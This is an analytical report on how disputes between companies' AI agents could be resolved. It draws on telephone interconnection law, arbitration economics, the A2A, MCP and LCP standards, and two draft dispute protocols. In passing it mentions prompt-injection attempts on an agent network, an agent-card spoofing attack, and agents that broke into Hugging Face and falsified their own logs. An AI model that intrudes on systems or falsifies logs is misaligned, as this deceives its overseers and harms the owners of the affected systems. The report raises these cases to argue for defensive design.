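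The FCC's *Advancing IP Interconnection* (2025) puts the incumbents' share of the local telephone market at 99.7% when the law passed. Their traditional lines now make up 3.1% of voice subscriptions. This comparison overstates the law's effect, because the second figure excludes the internet-based telephone service that incumbents sell, and because much of the change came from mobile phones and cable. At the end of 1999, almost four years after the law passed, competitors had only about 4% of local lines. Still, mobile and cable companies could hardly have sold a phone service that did not reach the incumbents' customers. The duty to connect was probably necessary for competition, but much of that competition also depended on new technology.

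New technology has also made the incumbents' special duty outdated. The FCC never applied it to internet-based calls, which by June 2024 made up about three-quarters of residential landline service. Incumbents still have to maintain old switching equipment for any carrier that wants to connect through it. AT&T says its old copper networks cost more than $6 billion a year, though connecting competitors can account for only part of that.

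In October 2025 the FCC proposed to stop enforcing the duty by the end of 2028. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade group for competing carriers, argues that the FCC cannot drop the duty without a replacement. Rural companies accept the end of the duty but want rules for internet-based connections first, according to *Reply Comments* (2026) from their association, NTCA, which was still asking for such rules in June. Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs* reports that they also object to paying a disproportionate share of the cost of the change. A duty to connect agents could become outdated much sooner if lawmakers wrote it around the protocols of 2026.

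### Two internet disputes without an arbitrator

Internet networks connect in two main ways. In transit, one network pays another to carry its traffic to and from the whole internet. In peering, two networks exchange traffic between their own customers, usually without payment. Peering usually works, and most of it is informal. Packet Clearing House surveyed 1.9 million peering arrangements in 2016 and found that more than 99.9% had no written contract.

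When networks can't agree on peering terms, no American regulator can set them the way a state commission can for telephone companies. The FCC gave itself some power in 2015 to hear complaints about how home internet providers connect with other networks. It gave up that power in 2017 and reclaimed it in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck down the new rules in January 2025.

On 5 October 2005, Level 3, a large network, cut its peering link with Cogent, a competitor known for low prices. Level 3 complained that Cogent sent it far more traffic than it took in return and ought to pay. Cogent refused. Neither company bought transit that would have carried the traffic another way, so customers who had only Level 3 could not reach customers who had only Cogent. Both companies' equipment was doing what its owners wanted, unlike in the case of a false route, which engineers fix by phone.

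Each company tried to use the outage against the other. Cogent offered a year of free service to customers who depended on Level 3 alone. But both companies had customers who were paying for access to the whole internet and not getting it, and after two days of complaints Level 3 restored the link until 9 November. On 28 October the companies announced a settlement under which they would keep exchanging traffic without charge, with payments due if either failed to meet certain obligations. Level 3 had given Cogent months of notice before October without getting a deal, so the outage and the second deadline seem to have produced the settlement.

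Cogent's dispute with Hurricane Electric, by contrast, has not been resolved. It concerns IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, which most networks run alongside the old one. Hurricane Electric built a large IPv6 network early and wanted to peer with Cogent, which declined. Neither would pay a third network to reach the other over IPv6. At a network operators' conference in October 2009, Hurricane Electric presented a cake with a plea for peering written in icing, but Cogent still refused. In 2025, customers with only one of the two networks still could not reach customers with only the other over IPv6.

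The deadlock has lasted because it does the two companies so little harm. When an IPv6 connection fails, most software tries the old address system, often so quickly that the user notices nothing. A business that does need the missing connections can buy service from a second network. In 2005 customers also suffered most, but they could see whom to blame and threatened to leave.

Agent operators could end up in the second kind of deadlock. If one company's booking agent cannot deal with a hotel group's agent, it may book elsewhere. The customer pays a little more and never learns that a dispute exists, so neither company is under pressure to end it.

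### Final-offer arbitration

An arbitrator can end a deadlock, but the prospect of arbitration may also discourage compromise. If the companies expect the arbitrator to split the difference, each has a reason to make an extreme demand. Final-offer arbitration removes that reason, because each side submits one offer and the arbitrator must choose one of them unchanged. American baseball has settled players' salaries this way since 1974. The FCC's rules also require it, with some exceptions, in cases the FCC takes over from a state commission.

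Suppose a marketplace and an agent developer disagree about the fee for each order an agent places. The arbitrator will pick whichever offer is closer to the fee it considers fair, which both sides believe is equally likely to be any amount between $1 and $3. The developer offers $1, and the marketplace has to decide what to ask for.

| The marketplace asks for | Its chance of winning | Average fee under final-offer arbitration | Fee if the arbitrator splits the difference |
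|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 75% | $1.75 | $1.50 |
| $3 | 50% | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| $4 | 25% | $1.75 | $2.50 |
| $5 | 0% | $1.00 | $3.00 |

If the marketplace asks for $4, the midpoint between the offers is $2.50. The marketplace wins only if the arbitrator's figure is higher than that, which happens a quarter of the time. The average fee is a quarter of $4 plus three-quarters of $1, or $1.75. Asking for $3 would give a higher average. If the arbitrator instead splits the difference, every extra dollar the marketplace demands raises the fee by 50 cents.

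The same reasoning applies to the developer, whose best offer against a demand of $3 is $1. The offers are then $2 apart, and the gap depends on how predictable the arbitrator is. If both sides expected the arbitrator's figure to fall between $1.50 and $2.50, those would be their best offers. Published past rulings would help to narrow the range. A settlement at $2 gives both sides the same average result as arbitration, without the risk or the arbitrator's bill. The FCC's rules allow time for a settlement by making the arbitrator wait at least fifteen days after receiving the final offers.

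The method suits disputes over fees much better than disputes over safety. If one company proposes to admit an agent with no limits and the other proposes to ban it permanently, the arbitrator should be able to reject both. Similarly, the FCC's rules let the arbitrator ask for new offers or impose a different result when an offer doesn't comply with the law.

### What operators can agree beforehand

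Suppose a factory's agent orders parts from a supplier's agent for "delivery by Friday". The supplier's agent takes "delivery" to mean handing the parts to a haulier, while the factory's agent takes it to mean their arrival. The parts leave on Friday and arrive on Tuesday, so the production line stands idle on Monday. Each company has records showing that its agent acted correctly under its own definition.

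To address this, Reid and colleagues recommend in their report on multi-agent systems that a contract between the two companies first define key terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". Software that checks the format of messages would not have helped, because both agents put a valid date in the right field. Reid and colleagues also recommend that both agents state the terms in a fixed form before they commit, so that a person or a monitoring program can spot the difference. The principals should then have a cooling-off period to cancel.

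The contract can also require the companies to test their agents together in a shared, realistic environment. A test order with a slow haulier would probably have exposed the mismatch. If the counterparty won't take part or isn't yet known, a company can build stand-ins for the counterparty's agents, but the results then depend on its guesses about how those agents work. Agents given the same task can also act differently from one run to the next, so a single successful test proves little. The companies would be wise to repeat the tests whenever either developer changes its model, given how differently versions of one developer's model behaved in the programming-language experiment.

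When the parts still arrive late, the contract needs a rule for deciding whose interpretation counts, or each principal will insist on its own agent's. The simplest rule is that the contract's definition prevails over whatever either agent understood, so if the contract defines "delivery" as arrival, the supplier pays for Monday.

For disputes about what the agents did, Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the records of its own agent's actions. A signature prevents the company from changing its story later, though it doesn't prove that the record is true. Where two signed records disagree, an arbitrator can see what to investigate. The contract could also borrow from section 252 and let the arbitrator decide from the available evidence if a company withholds its logs.

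The two developers are not parties to this contract, but they may hold the most useful logs and may be the only ones who can rerun the exact model version. Each operator therefore needs a matching promise from its own developer to keep that evidence and hand it over. A small operator may not have the bargaining power to get one.

### Agreements and model clauses so far

Few contracts of this kind are public. A related arrangement is a 2025 trial run by Swift, the bank messaging network. Reid and colleagues report that thirteen banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' data. The trial suggests that competitors may be willing to share a system, but all the banks wanted to catch the same criminals, so it is little evidence of how they would handle a dispute in which one of them had to lose money.

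The European Union published model contract clauses in March 2025 for public bodies that buy AI systems. They cover matters such as record-keeping, human oversight and the buyer's right to audit the vendor. If the factory's own agent were at fault, these clauses would let the factory demand records from the agent's vendor. They would not give the factory a claim against the developer of the supplier's agent.

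In 2024, the United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law that more directly addresses the question in the server purchase, whether an agent's acceptance binds its operator. It lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. For example, two companies could agree that any order of up to $10,000 that an agent signs binds its operator, and that larger orders need a person's approval. A model law has no force until a country enacts it, but courts in many places would probably respect such a clause anyway as an ordinary contract term.

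### Whether the law should make companies admit agents

All these terms depend on both companies wanting a deal. If the larger one doesn't, as with Amazon and Perplexity, a small developer might want a law like section 251 for agents. The rule that an incumbent must treat others as well as it treats itself would matter most, because Amazon runs its own shopping agents. Amazon could still require agents to identify themselves, but it would have to hold its own agents to the same standard. Developers would then have less reason to disguise their agents.

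The main objection is that an agent can do far more damage than a telephone call from another network, because it can place orders, change accounts and pass on malicious instructions it has picked up elsewhere. Reid and colleagues cite a study that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant such instructions on Moltbook, a social network for agents. A law that required a company to admit every agent would stop it from turning away strangers' agents that might be hostile.

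The telephone rules allowed refusals on safety grounds, but an incumbent worried about its network's reliability had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the particular connection would cause specific and significant harm. This test is sensible for telephone equipment, because engineers can examine the equipment before connecting it and it mostly stays the same afterward. The test is too strict for agents, because a developer can replace the model overnight and a single malicious web page can change what an agent does in the middle of a task. The store may therefore have no proof until the harm has happened.

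The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 makes the largest messaging services connect with smaller ones that ask. The large services can take measures to protect security and privacy, provided these are strictly necessary and proportionate and the company can justify them. A similar rule for agents would let a store demand identification, spending limits and signed records from every agent, but probably wouldn't let it ban all outside agents while running its own.

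The store would also have to be able to suspend an agent immediately and defend the decision afterwards. Section 252's nine months would be far too long to wait for a ruling on the suspension, because a developer whose agent is shut out of the largest store for that long may go out of business before winning the case. A week or two would be more reasonable for a provisional ruling on whether the suspension stands, and a slower procedure could handle the arguments about fees.

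Lawmakers would have to decide which companies to cover. The 1996 law put its heaviest duties on companies that held almost the whole local market and lighter ones on small rural companies. A duty on only the largest platforms would be easier to justify than one on every website, which would burden shops that have no power to exclude anyone and no staff to vet agents. But the largest platforms can also best afford six years of litigation over the rules.

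If the law takes away a store's right to refuse an agent, the developer or operator that asked for access should pay for what the agent does, not the store. It should provide a deposit or insurance before the agent enters. This would make entry more expensive for the small developers that the duty to admit agents is meant to help, but for most of them it would still cost less than litigating against Amazon in two federal courts.

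## What the agent communication standards provide when a task goes wrong

Before a company can claim against another company's deposit or go to an arbitrator, it has to show whose agent it dealt with and what the two agents agreed. Much of that evidence has to come from the agents' messages, and two open standards increasingly determine their contents. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets agents from different makers give each other tasks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, connects an agent to tools and data. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, is dated 12 March 2026, and MCP's largest revision so far is dated 28 July 2026.

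A2A already connects different companies' products. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Huawei uses it to link its phone assistant, Celia, with the agents inside apps. Tencent's WeChat is among the first major apps to connect to phone makers' assistants this way.

### A parts order sent through A2A

Suppose the factory and the supplier that disagreed about "delivery by Friday" both use A2A. The factory's agent starts by reading the supplier's agent card, a file that describes the supplier's agent and is usually kept at a fixed address on the supplier's website. The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires the card to include the agent's name, version, skills and web address. The card may also name the company that provides the agent, but it has no field for the developer of the agent's underlying model.

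The factory's agent then sends a message ordering the parts. The supplier's agent can reply with a single message or open a task, which has its own ID and a state that changes as the work proceeds. A2A defines nine task states. In the six below, the supplier's agent has stopped work on the task.

| State | In the parts order | Final? |
|---|---|---|
| Input required | The supplier's agent asks for a delivery address | No |
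| Authorisation required | It needs someone to approve a rush fee | No |
| Completed | It reports that it has handled the order | Yes |
| Failed | An error in the supplier's stock system ends the task | Yes |
| Cancelled | The factory called off the order in time | Yes |
| Rejected | The supplier's agent declines the order | Yes |

A task in a final state accepts no more messages. If the parts arrive on Tuesday but the supplier's agent reported the order complete the previous Friday, the factory's agent cannot add a complaint to the same task. It can open a new task that refers to the old one, but the supplier's agent can reject the new task.

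A2A also defines nine errors of its own, all for problems with exchanging messages, such as a missing task, an unreadable file type or an unsupported protocol version. If parts arrive late, A2A reports no error, because every message was valid. The supplier's agent decides when to mark a task completed, and A2A has no state for a disputed result.

### What the record proves

The supplier's agent keeps the official record of the task and decides which messages stay in it. The record may omit messages sent before the task opened, although the agents may well have discussed the delivery date in them. The factory can keep its own copies, but A2A does not require agents to sign messages, so the supplier could accuse the factory of altering its copies. The required encryption protects messages in transit but does not give either company proof that it could show an arbitrator.

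If the supplier deletes the task, the factory's agent gets a "not found" error when it asks for the record. It would get the same error if the task had never existed or belonged to another customer. This prevents strangers from finding out about other people's tasks, but an arbitrator could not tell from the error whether the supplier had destroyed evidence.

Even a complete record would show only what the agents exchanged. A2A lets agents work together without revealing their plans, memory or tools, and competitors would probably insist on that privacy. If any record explains why the supplier's agent took "delivery" to mean handing the parts to a haulier, it would be in the logs of the supplier or the agent's developer.

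The supplier can sign its agent card, though it does not have to. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address, so that tasks go to the attacker. Checking the signature exposes the change. As Ghumare explains, a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card, but the factory must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it. The Agentic AI Foundation therefore overstates what signed cards do when it describes them as a means of "cryptographic identity verification".

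The factory's agent doesn't need a card, because only agents that receive tasks publish one. The supplier has to identify it by its login credentials, which may not show who it is acting for. *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols* (Rosenberg and Jennings, 2025) describes a travel company's agent that uses the company's account to deal with an airline's agent. The airline can then identify the travel company from the login, but not the traveller.

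The factory can also ask the supplier's agent to cancel the task. The agent must try but may not succeed. A2A has no operation for undoing finished work. Only someone with access to a task can cancel it, so Hugging Face could not have used A2A to stop OpenAI's agents, because it had not given them a task.

### What MCP adds and leaves out

If the supplier's agent books the haulier through an online tool, it may use MCP. The July version makes a mistake at this step easier to investigate. A tool can now ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files, only while it is handling a request from that user's software (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Investigators can therefore trace each question to something the user or the agent started. The new version also standardises the names of trace identifiers, which are codes that travel with a request from one system to the next. An investigator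 could use these codes to match the supplier's logs to the haulier's, provided both companies kept their logs and handed them over.

Other changes leave more of the record-keeping to each company. MCP no longer assigns an ID to a whole session of requests. Instead, each request carries the sending software's self-reported name and version. The maintainers are also retiring MCP's logging feature in favour of general monitoring tools. These are sensible choices for running a large service, but a company that keeps poor logs will get little help from MCP in a dispute.

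### Five things a dispute would need

| What the parties need | A2A 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verified identity of the agent and its operator | Login credentials, plus an optional signed card for the agent that receives the task | Stricter login checks, but software states its own name |
| A log that reveals tampering | No | No, though trace identifiers help to match separate logs |
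| A contact for incidents | No, at most the provider's website | No |
| A stop request the other side must honour | A cancel request that may fail | A cancel request in an optional extension |
| A named forum for disputes | No | No |

Companies can fill most of these gaps without waiting for a new version of A2A. An agent card can list extensions to the standard and mark one as required, so that the agent refuses requests from agents that don't support it. A marketplace could write an extension that requires signed messages, an emergency contact and a named arbitrator, and admit only agents that use it, but nobody can impose this requirement across the open web.

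### The Legal Context Protocol

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is an open standard for recording which terms applied to an agent's purchase. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private arbitrations, launched it on 24 June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger. Google and IBM are among the protocol's founding contributors.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains how the protocol works. Before the factory's agent commits to the order, it retrieves the supplier's terms and checks them against a fingerprint the supplier has quoted, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one word is changed. If the agent accepts the terms, the fingerprint goes into the payment record and each company keeps a copy of the text.

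Suppose the terms define "delivery" as arrival at the factory. If the supplier later produces a version that defines it as handing the parts to a haulier, the fingerprint won't match. The companies could settle which version they agreed to in minutes, without reading either agent's logs. But nobody can reconstruct the text from the fingerprint, so a company that loses its copy depends on the other's. If the terms never defined "delivery", a matching fingerprint only proves that the companies agreed to vague terms.

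The fingerprint also doesn't show that the factory had authorised its agent to accept the terms. AP2 mandates are meant to record that authorisation. The association concedes that LCP does not make an agreement enforceable, but points out that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, already allows electronic agents to form contracts without human review.

LCP also lets the parties choose the governing law and a procedure for disputes, so it can provide the forum that A2A and MCP lack. The association sells arbitration and would benefit if companies named it, but they can choose someone else. The standard is free to use, and its founders intend to hand it to a neutral foundation.

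Accounts differ on whether LCP can stop a purchase. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reported in September that LCP halts expensive or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. The association describes it as an audit trail that does not slow or block a deal. The association helps run the standard, so its description is probably right, but a buyer's own software could still read the terms and pause an unusual purchase for approval.

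### Who governs the standards

Both A2A and MCP belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The foundation started in December 2025 with projects from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block, and A2A joined on 17 August 2026. The foundation had 247 member organisations that month, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). AlgeriaTech (2026) lists Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among its backers. David Nalley has chaired the governing board since February.

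This is one of the few places where the main rival developers already work together, but the work it describes in public concerns specifications, not complaints about agents. Its technical meetings deal with new versions and the retirement of old features, according to Ghumare. MCP's maintainers now require a matching test before they approve a change to the standard. Such tests check whether software follows the specification, and the supplier's agent could pass all of them and still deliver the parts late.

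Membership in the Linux Foundation's A2A project does not seem to oblige a company to admit other members' agents. Amazon's cloud division helped found the project, but Amazon plans to shut Google's and OpenAI's agents out of its store.

### Agent identity at the IETF

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is considering standards for agents. The IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* proposes giving each agent its own identity and access tokens limited to the operations its user permits. Such tokens might have prevented the server purchase in which an agent relied on an outdated $20,000 limit. If the buyer had replaced the token when it lowered the limit, and the marketplace had checked the token before closing the deal, the order would have failed.

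On 23 July 2026, engineers met in Vienna to consider forming a working group on agent communication. According to the IETF slides for the session, identity would stay with an existing group, WIMSE, which already works on it for software and agents. The news site Forkast reported that the new group would develop a protocol for long two-way sessions between agents and coordinate with A2A and MCP.

Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, reports that participants rejected the initial scope by 124 to 38. Hayes also describes the group as already chartered, but according to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), the shows of hands were non-binding and the decision was left to the mailing list. Because the scope is in dispute, a finished standard is probably a long way off.

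### Whether dispute rules belong in a communication standard

Competitors can agree on a message format much more easily than on who should pay when an agent makes a mistake. A2A has more than 150 supporting organisations, and some would probably leave if they had to accept another member's choice of judge. Suitable rules also vary by country and type of conflict, so a rule written for late deliveries of parts would be of little use after a data leak. A standards body that judged its members could also face the kind of lawsuits that RIPE NCC's board feared when engineers asked the organisation to punish route hijackers.

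The Legal Context Protocol's developers reply that nobody deals with disputes when every standard leaves them to somebody else. In *The Problem*, they count more than twenty standards for agents' purchases as of March 2026 and find that none covers what happens when a transaction goes wrong, a gap they call "structural, not accidental". This slightly understates what AP2 provides, since its mandates can at least serve as evidence. Rosenberg and Jennings make the more basic argument that language models will inevitably make mistakes, so the protocols that agents use should be designed to manage the resulting harm.

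A standard can preserve evidence without deciding who is right. A2A could require signed messages, an emergency contact and a minimum period for keeping task records, and leave disputes to be settled under contracts or in court. The main drawback would be weaker privacy, which A2A currently protects by advising companies to log as little sensitive information as possible. Storing cryptographic hashes of messages instead of the messages themselves would reduce this problem, but somebody would still need to keep the originals.

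A binding stop request is harder to justify, because if any company could halt any agent, it could sabotage its rivals. A standard could instead require an agent's operator to acknowledge a signed request from the owner of an affected system and pass it to a person within a few minutes. This would be slower than an automatic stop but much harder to abuse.

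## Two draft protocols for disputes between agents

A2A and MCP do not include a procedure for resolving disputes, so two start-up founders have each drafted one. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) sets out how agents file a claim and exchange evidence. *ADRP*, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (Stone, 2026), also sets out who decides, how fast and for what fee. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF has endorsed neither.

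Kotecha's draft expired in April 2026 and has not been replaced. The first version of Stone's draft, from the same month, was intended to become an internet standard. The version from 4 September is intended only to be informational and will expire in March 2027. As of mid-November, it was the latest version, and no part of the IETF had adopted it.

Neither founder seems to have published a decided case. Kotecha describes their own company, Consulate, as the protocol's "first production deployment", and *Consulate*, its entry in MCP Playground's directory of tools for agents, shows that it offers a hosted service. The draft lists an AI arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases, but only as a sample entry. *SwarmSync*, the page for Stone's company of the same name on the launch site Product Hunt, had no reviews and two followers in May 2026, but this is weak evidence because the page was only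 days old.

### How Kotecha's protocol handles a claim

In Kotecha's sample case, one company's agent claims $5,000 because an online service took longer to respond than the agreed 200 milliseconds. The agent files the claim with a dispute service, a server that both companies have agreed to use. The dispute service notifies the other company's agent, which can admit or deny each part of the claim and make a counterclaim. Both sides then submit evidence, and a panel of AI or human adjudicators issues an award. If the other side never answers, the dispute service may rule against it by default.

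Each piece of evidence needs a hash (a fingerprint of the file), a timestamp and the signature of whoever submitted it. The service also logs every step of the case, and each log entry includes the previous entry's hash, so a change to an old entry shows up in all the later ones.

These rules protect evidence only after someone hashes it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had learned to falsify their own logs, and a hash would have preserved a false log. The service can also sign log entries itself, so a dishonest service could rewrite an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. The companies would notice only if they had kept their own copies.

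The companies choose the method of resolution in their contract. Expert determination suits the slow service, because an expert can read the response times and apply a formula that the contract already contains. Binding arbitration is for claims that need legal judgement, and mediation is for companies that want to keep working together. A contract can also combine them. (Kotecha seems to have replaced the word "arbitration" with "dispute" throughout, since the draft relies on a "Federal Dispute Act" that doesn't exist.)

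The panel issues its award as a data file for the agents and a PDF for people and courts, and every member signs both. The award gives the findings, the reasoning, the remedy and a deadline. In the sample case, two AI judges and one human order the slow company to pay $5,000 within 30 days.

Kotecha's draft doesn't cover procedural rules, fees, enforcement, or how an AI adjudicator should reach a decision. A common format would still let a company change dispute services without rebuilding its agents. But the two companies have to agree on those difficult matters themselves, and the "legally enforceable outcomes" Kotecha promises depend on the contract they write.

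### A dispute policy signed in advance

Stone starts by observing that a perfect record of what an agent did doesn't prove that the agent did what its principal wanted. For the hotel room in the wrong Portland, such a record would prove that the agent booked a room in Maine, but not that its principal wanted one there. According to the companion draft *ATXN* (2026), the record comes from Conduit, SwarmSync's tool for logging an agent's activity in a web browser, or from another independent recorder.

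Before an agent starts work, its principal signs an arbitration mandate that sets out the list of arbitrators, the governing law, the fee schedule and what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. The principal can replace the mandate at any time, but the old one still applies to deals already under way. The parties would find it hard to agree on these terms after a dispute had begun, because each would prefer the arbitrator or law that favoured it.

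However, each principal signs its own mandate, and Stone gives no rule for resolving conflicts between mandates. If the buyer's mandate requires a refund after a missed deadline and the seller's requires payment, the arbitrators have no basis for choosing between them. Businesses have long had the same problem when purchase orders and invoices have different terms.

An agent can flag a problem, but only a principal can file a dispute. Stone's legal reason is that the agent carries out the deal but is not a party to it. The rule also prevents an agent from spending its principal's money on filing fees. The principal has 72 hours to act on a flag in a smaller deal and 14 days in a larger one. A company can appoint somebody, such as its compliance team, to file on its behalf.

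### Disputes for code and disputes for arbitrators

Stone divides disputes into two classes. Code settles the first class from the signed records, and these disputes must never go to an arbitrator. Arbitrators settle the second class.

| Settled by code | Settled by arbitrators |
|---|---|
| Someone has altered the record of delivery | The work fails the agreed checks |
| The agent acted outside its signed order | The order was vague or contradictory |
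| The agent's authority had already ended | The work arrived late |
| The timestamps are in an impossible order | The work passes the checks but is no use to the buyer |
| Outside data contradicts the record | |

If the signed order for the servers had set a limit of $10,000, for example, code could have detected a price above that limit. A party may try to misclassify its complaint, so Stone requires the software to check each claim against the evidence and reclassify or reject any that don't match.

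Each order has to include acceptance checks that a computer can run on the result, so that code can settle more disputes. A check might look for certain words, test a file's format or run a small agreed program. The buyer can also mark an item for human review. The seller wins automatically if every check passes, and the case goes to arbitrators if there are no checks.

A careless check can leave the buyer worse off than no check. Suppose the order for the hotel room contained a check that the city was "Portland". The room in Maine would pass, and the hotel would keep the whole $250. The buyer could still try to claim that the room was useless, which is for arbitrators to decide, but Stone does not explain whether such a claim can override a passed check.

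### Tiers, fees and appeals

The lowest tier is for deals that settle instantly and allow no disputes. The other two work as follows.

| | Middle tier, up to $1,000 | Top tier, any amount |
|---|---|---|
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the price, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the price, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Arbitrators | Three AI arbitrators | Three people, with optional legal review |
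| Time for a ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |
| Limit on holding the money | 7 days | 21 days |

A payment company such as Stripe holds the money in escrow until the dispute ends. A buyer who does nothing within the filing period loses the right to dispute, and the seller gets paid. Card customers usually have 120 days to dispute a charge. With only 72 hours from the booking, many travellers would discover the mistake too late.

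A filer who wins gets the whole fee back. One who loses after presenting new evidence forfeits half, and one with a frivolous claim forfeits all of it. A filer who withdraws early gets 75% back. To discourage harassment, Stone also suggests that a principal dispute no more than 0.5% of its transactions in the previous 30 days. Applied literally, this would stop a business with fewer than 200 transactions a month from filing any disputes.

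A verifiable random function picks the arbitrators from the list. It combines the hash of the claim with a secret key to produce a result that anyone can check but only the key holder can predict. That should stop a filer from rewording a claim until it gets a friendly panel. Stone doesn't specify who holds the key, and whoever does could tell a filer which wording to use.

Either side can appeal once, for one and a half times the original fee. Five new arbitrators hear the appeal, with a quorum of four, and their ruling is final.

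A ruling is a new signed document that refers to the original record without changing it. It specifies whether the escrow company must pay the seller, refund the buyer or split the money. If there are several valid rulings, the latest applies and the older ones stay on file. This design is sensible because an investigator can still see what the agent did and what the first panel thought of it. Anyone can run a short published program to confirm which payment a ruling requires.

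However, that program checks the signature and credentials of one arbitrator, but not whether the arbitrator was on the panel for this case or whether the other members agreed. As written, it would accept a later ruling signed by a single dishonest arbitrator on the list. An extra check would fix this.

### The wrong Portland under Stone's rules

Stone also works through an example in which a small business places an order without naming a state and gets a $250 booking in Maine instead of Oregon.

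| State of the dispute | What happens |
|---|---|
| Flagged | The agent reports that the booking may be wrong |
| Filed | The business agrees within 72 hours, files a claim and pays a $25 fee |
| Assigned | The random draw picks three AI arbitrators |
| Evidence open | The business submits its order and the agent's reasoning. The hotel's side points out that the order contained no checks |
| Under review | The arbitrators find that the order was ambiguous and the agent's choice was reasonable |
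| Ruled | They award 70% to the business and 30% to the hotel |
| Settled | The escrow company pays $175 to the business and $75 to the hotel |

The business has won back only most of its money, so it forfeits half of its fee, or $12.50. Together with the $75 the hotel keeps, the mistake costs the business $87.50. The example omits the arbitrators' pay. The loser should pay them 2% of the price, or $5.

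Under Visa's rules, a cardholder who wrote only "Portland" would probably have lost the whole $250. Stone's result favors the buyer much more, at the expense of a hotel that described its room correctly and kept it ready. The arbitrators reduced the hotel's payment because the buyer had privately meant Oregon, whereas a court would usually hold the buyer to what it had told the hotel. The hotel would have good reason to appeal, because an appeal costs at most $37.50 and could recover $175. On average, the hotel would gain money by appealing if its chance of complete success is better than about 18%.

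The buyer's agent made the mistake, but its developer pays nothing because only the two principals, the business and the hotel, can be parties. Card disputes also leave the developer out, but Stone was writing new rules and could have included it. The hotel bears most of the loss, although it is least able to prevent another one. A hotel that understood this would probably refuse to sign up, unless agents brought it enough extra bookings to cover such losses.

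### Problems with the design

SwarmSync compiles the list of arbitrators and makes the recording tool. Random selection prevents either side from choosing its favourites, but it can't correct a list that is biased as a whole. Stone acknowledges the danger of one company dominating the list but leaves an independent alternative to a later version. A smaller conflict of interest is that forfeited fees may help fund the arbitrators, who would then gain when a filer loses.

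Stone also has conflicting rules for missed deadlines. In the table of tiers, the buyer gets a refund if the arbitrators are late. The text below it forbids treating a delay as a decision unless the parties agree, and recommends keeping the money in escrow while new arbitrators take over. The rule in the text makes more sense, because with automatic refunds a buyer with a weak case could win by overloading the arbitrators for four hours. The table is probably left over from an earlier version, but if one company implemented the table and another the text, the first would refund the buyer while the second kept the money in escrow.

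The four-hour deadline is a problem because Stone sets no separate period for the other side to answer. Stone's protocol also has no formal notice of the claim, whereas Kotecha's has messages for both notice and reply. If the four hours begin when the arbitrators take the case, a small hotel could lose the case while its manager is asleep. By contrast, a bank in a Mastercard dispute has 30 days to answer at the pre-arbitration stage.

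Human arbitrators may be hard to find at these rates. In a dispute over $1,001, three qualified people would have to rule within 24 hours and share about $20, plus anything the list receives from forfeited fees. The AI arbitrators in the middle tier would share $5 for a dispute over a $250 room, which could well cover their costs.

The first version covers only deals between American businesses. Stone excludes consumers and international trade because extra laws apply to them, so neither an ordinary traveller nor an American factory with a Canadian supplier could use the procedure. It also requires money in escrow, so it doesn't help a company when someone else's agent damages its server.

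### Stone's doubts about automatic resolution

Stone is unusually frank about the draft's main weakness, calling the idea that code will settle more than 90% of disputes "the most dangerous claim" anyone could make about the protocol. By Stone's account, existing platforms, including eBay and Upwork, settle between 60% and 95% of disputes automatically. At Kleros, an online arbitration service, about 40% of cases depend on how an ambiguous agreement is interpreted rather than on what somebody did.

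This approach depends on whether buyers write good checks. Stone requires a tool that turns plain English into checks, but leaves its design to others and warns that deals under $10 will not be economical without it. The tool would have to detect that "Portland" could mean either of two places, which the agent failed to do.

The design came out of an April 2026 session with a panel of agents, and the draft records dissents from three of them. Archaeologist gave the 90% target less than a 40% chance of being met. EpistemicAuditor gave a 25% chance that typical orders would have good enough checks to settle more than half of the disputes in the arbitrators' class. RemixForge thought postponing a model of each principal's preferences was probably a mistake. These figures are guesses by software, but the concern behind them is sound, and the card networks' trouble with vague instructions supports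 it.

Stone proposes a 90-day trial before any launch. At least 60% of disputes must settle automatically, no more than 2% may be frivolous, and the arbitrators may miss no more than 5% of their deadlines. The typical order must contain at least one meaningful check, and nobody may have challenged an arbitration mandate in court. This last condition would be easy to meet, because rulings in such a trial presumably don't move any money, so nobody has a reason to sue.

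The 60% target also measures the wrong thing. Stone expects silence to settle most deals, and a business that misses the 72-hour limit looks the same in the statistics as one that was satisfied. The trial should include a survey of a sample of buyers who didn't complain, to find out whether they got what they ordered.

### Whether AI arbitrators are good enough

AI arbitrators already exist outside these drafts. The American Arbitration Association introduced one in November 2025, the first from a major arbitration institution, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived* (2025). It decides only certain types of case, and LawNext's *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform* (2026) describes it as an arbitrator for construction disputes. Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise* reports that the developers of another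 service, Arbitrus, say it made nothing up in their own research, but a company's test of its own product is weak evidence.

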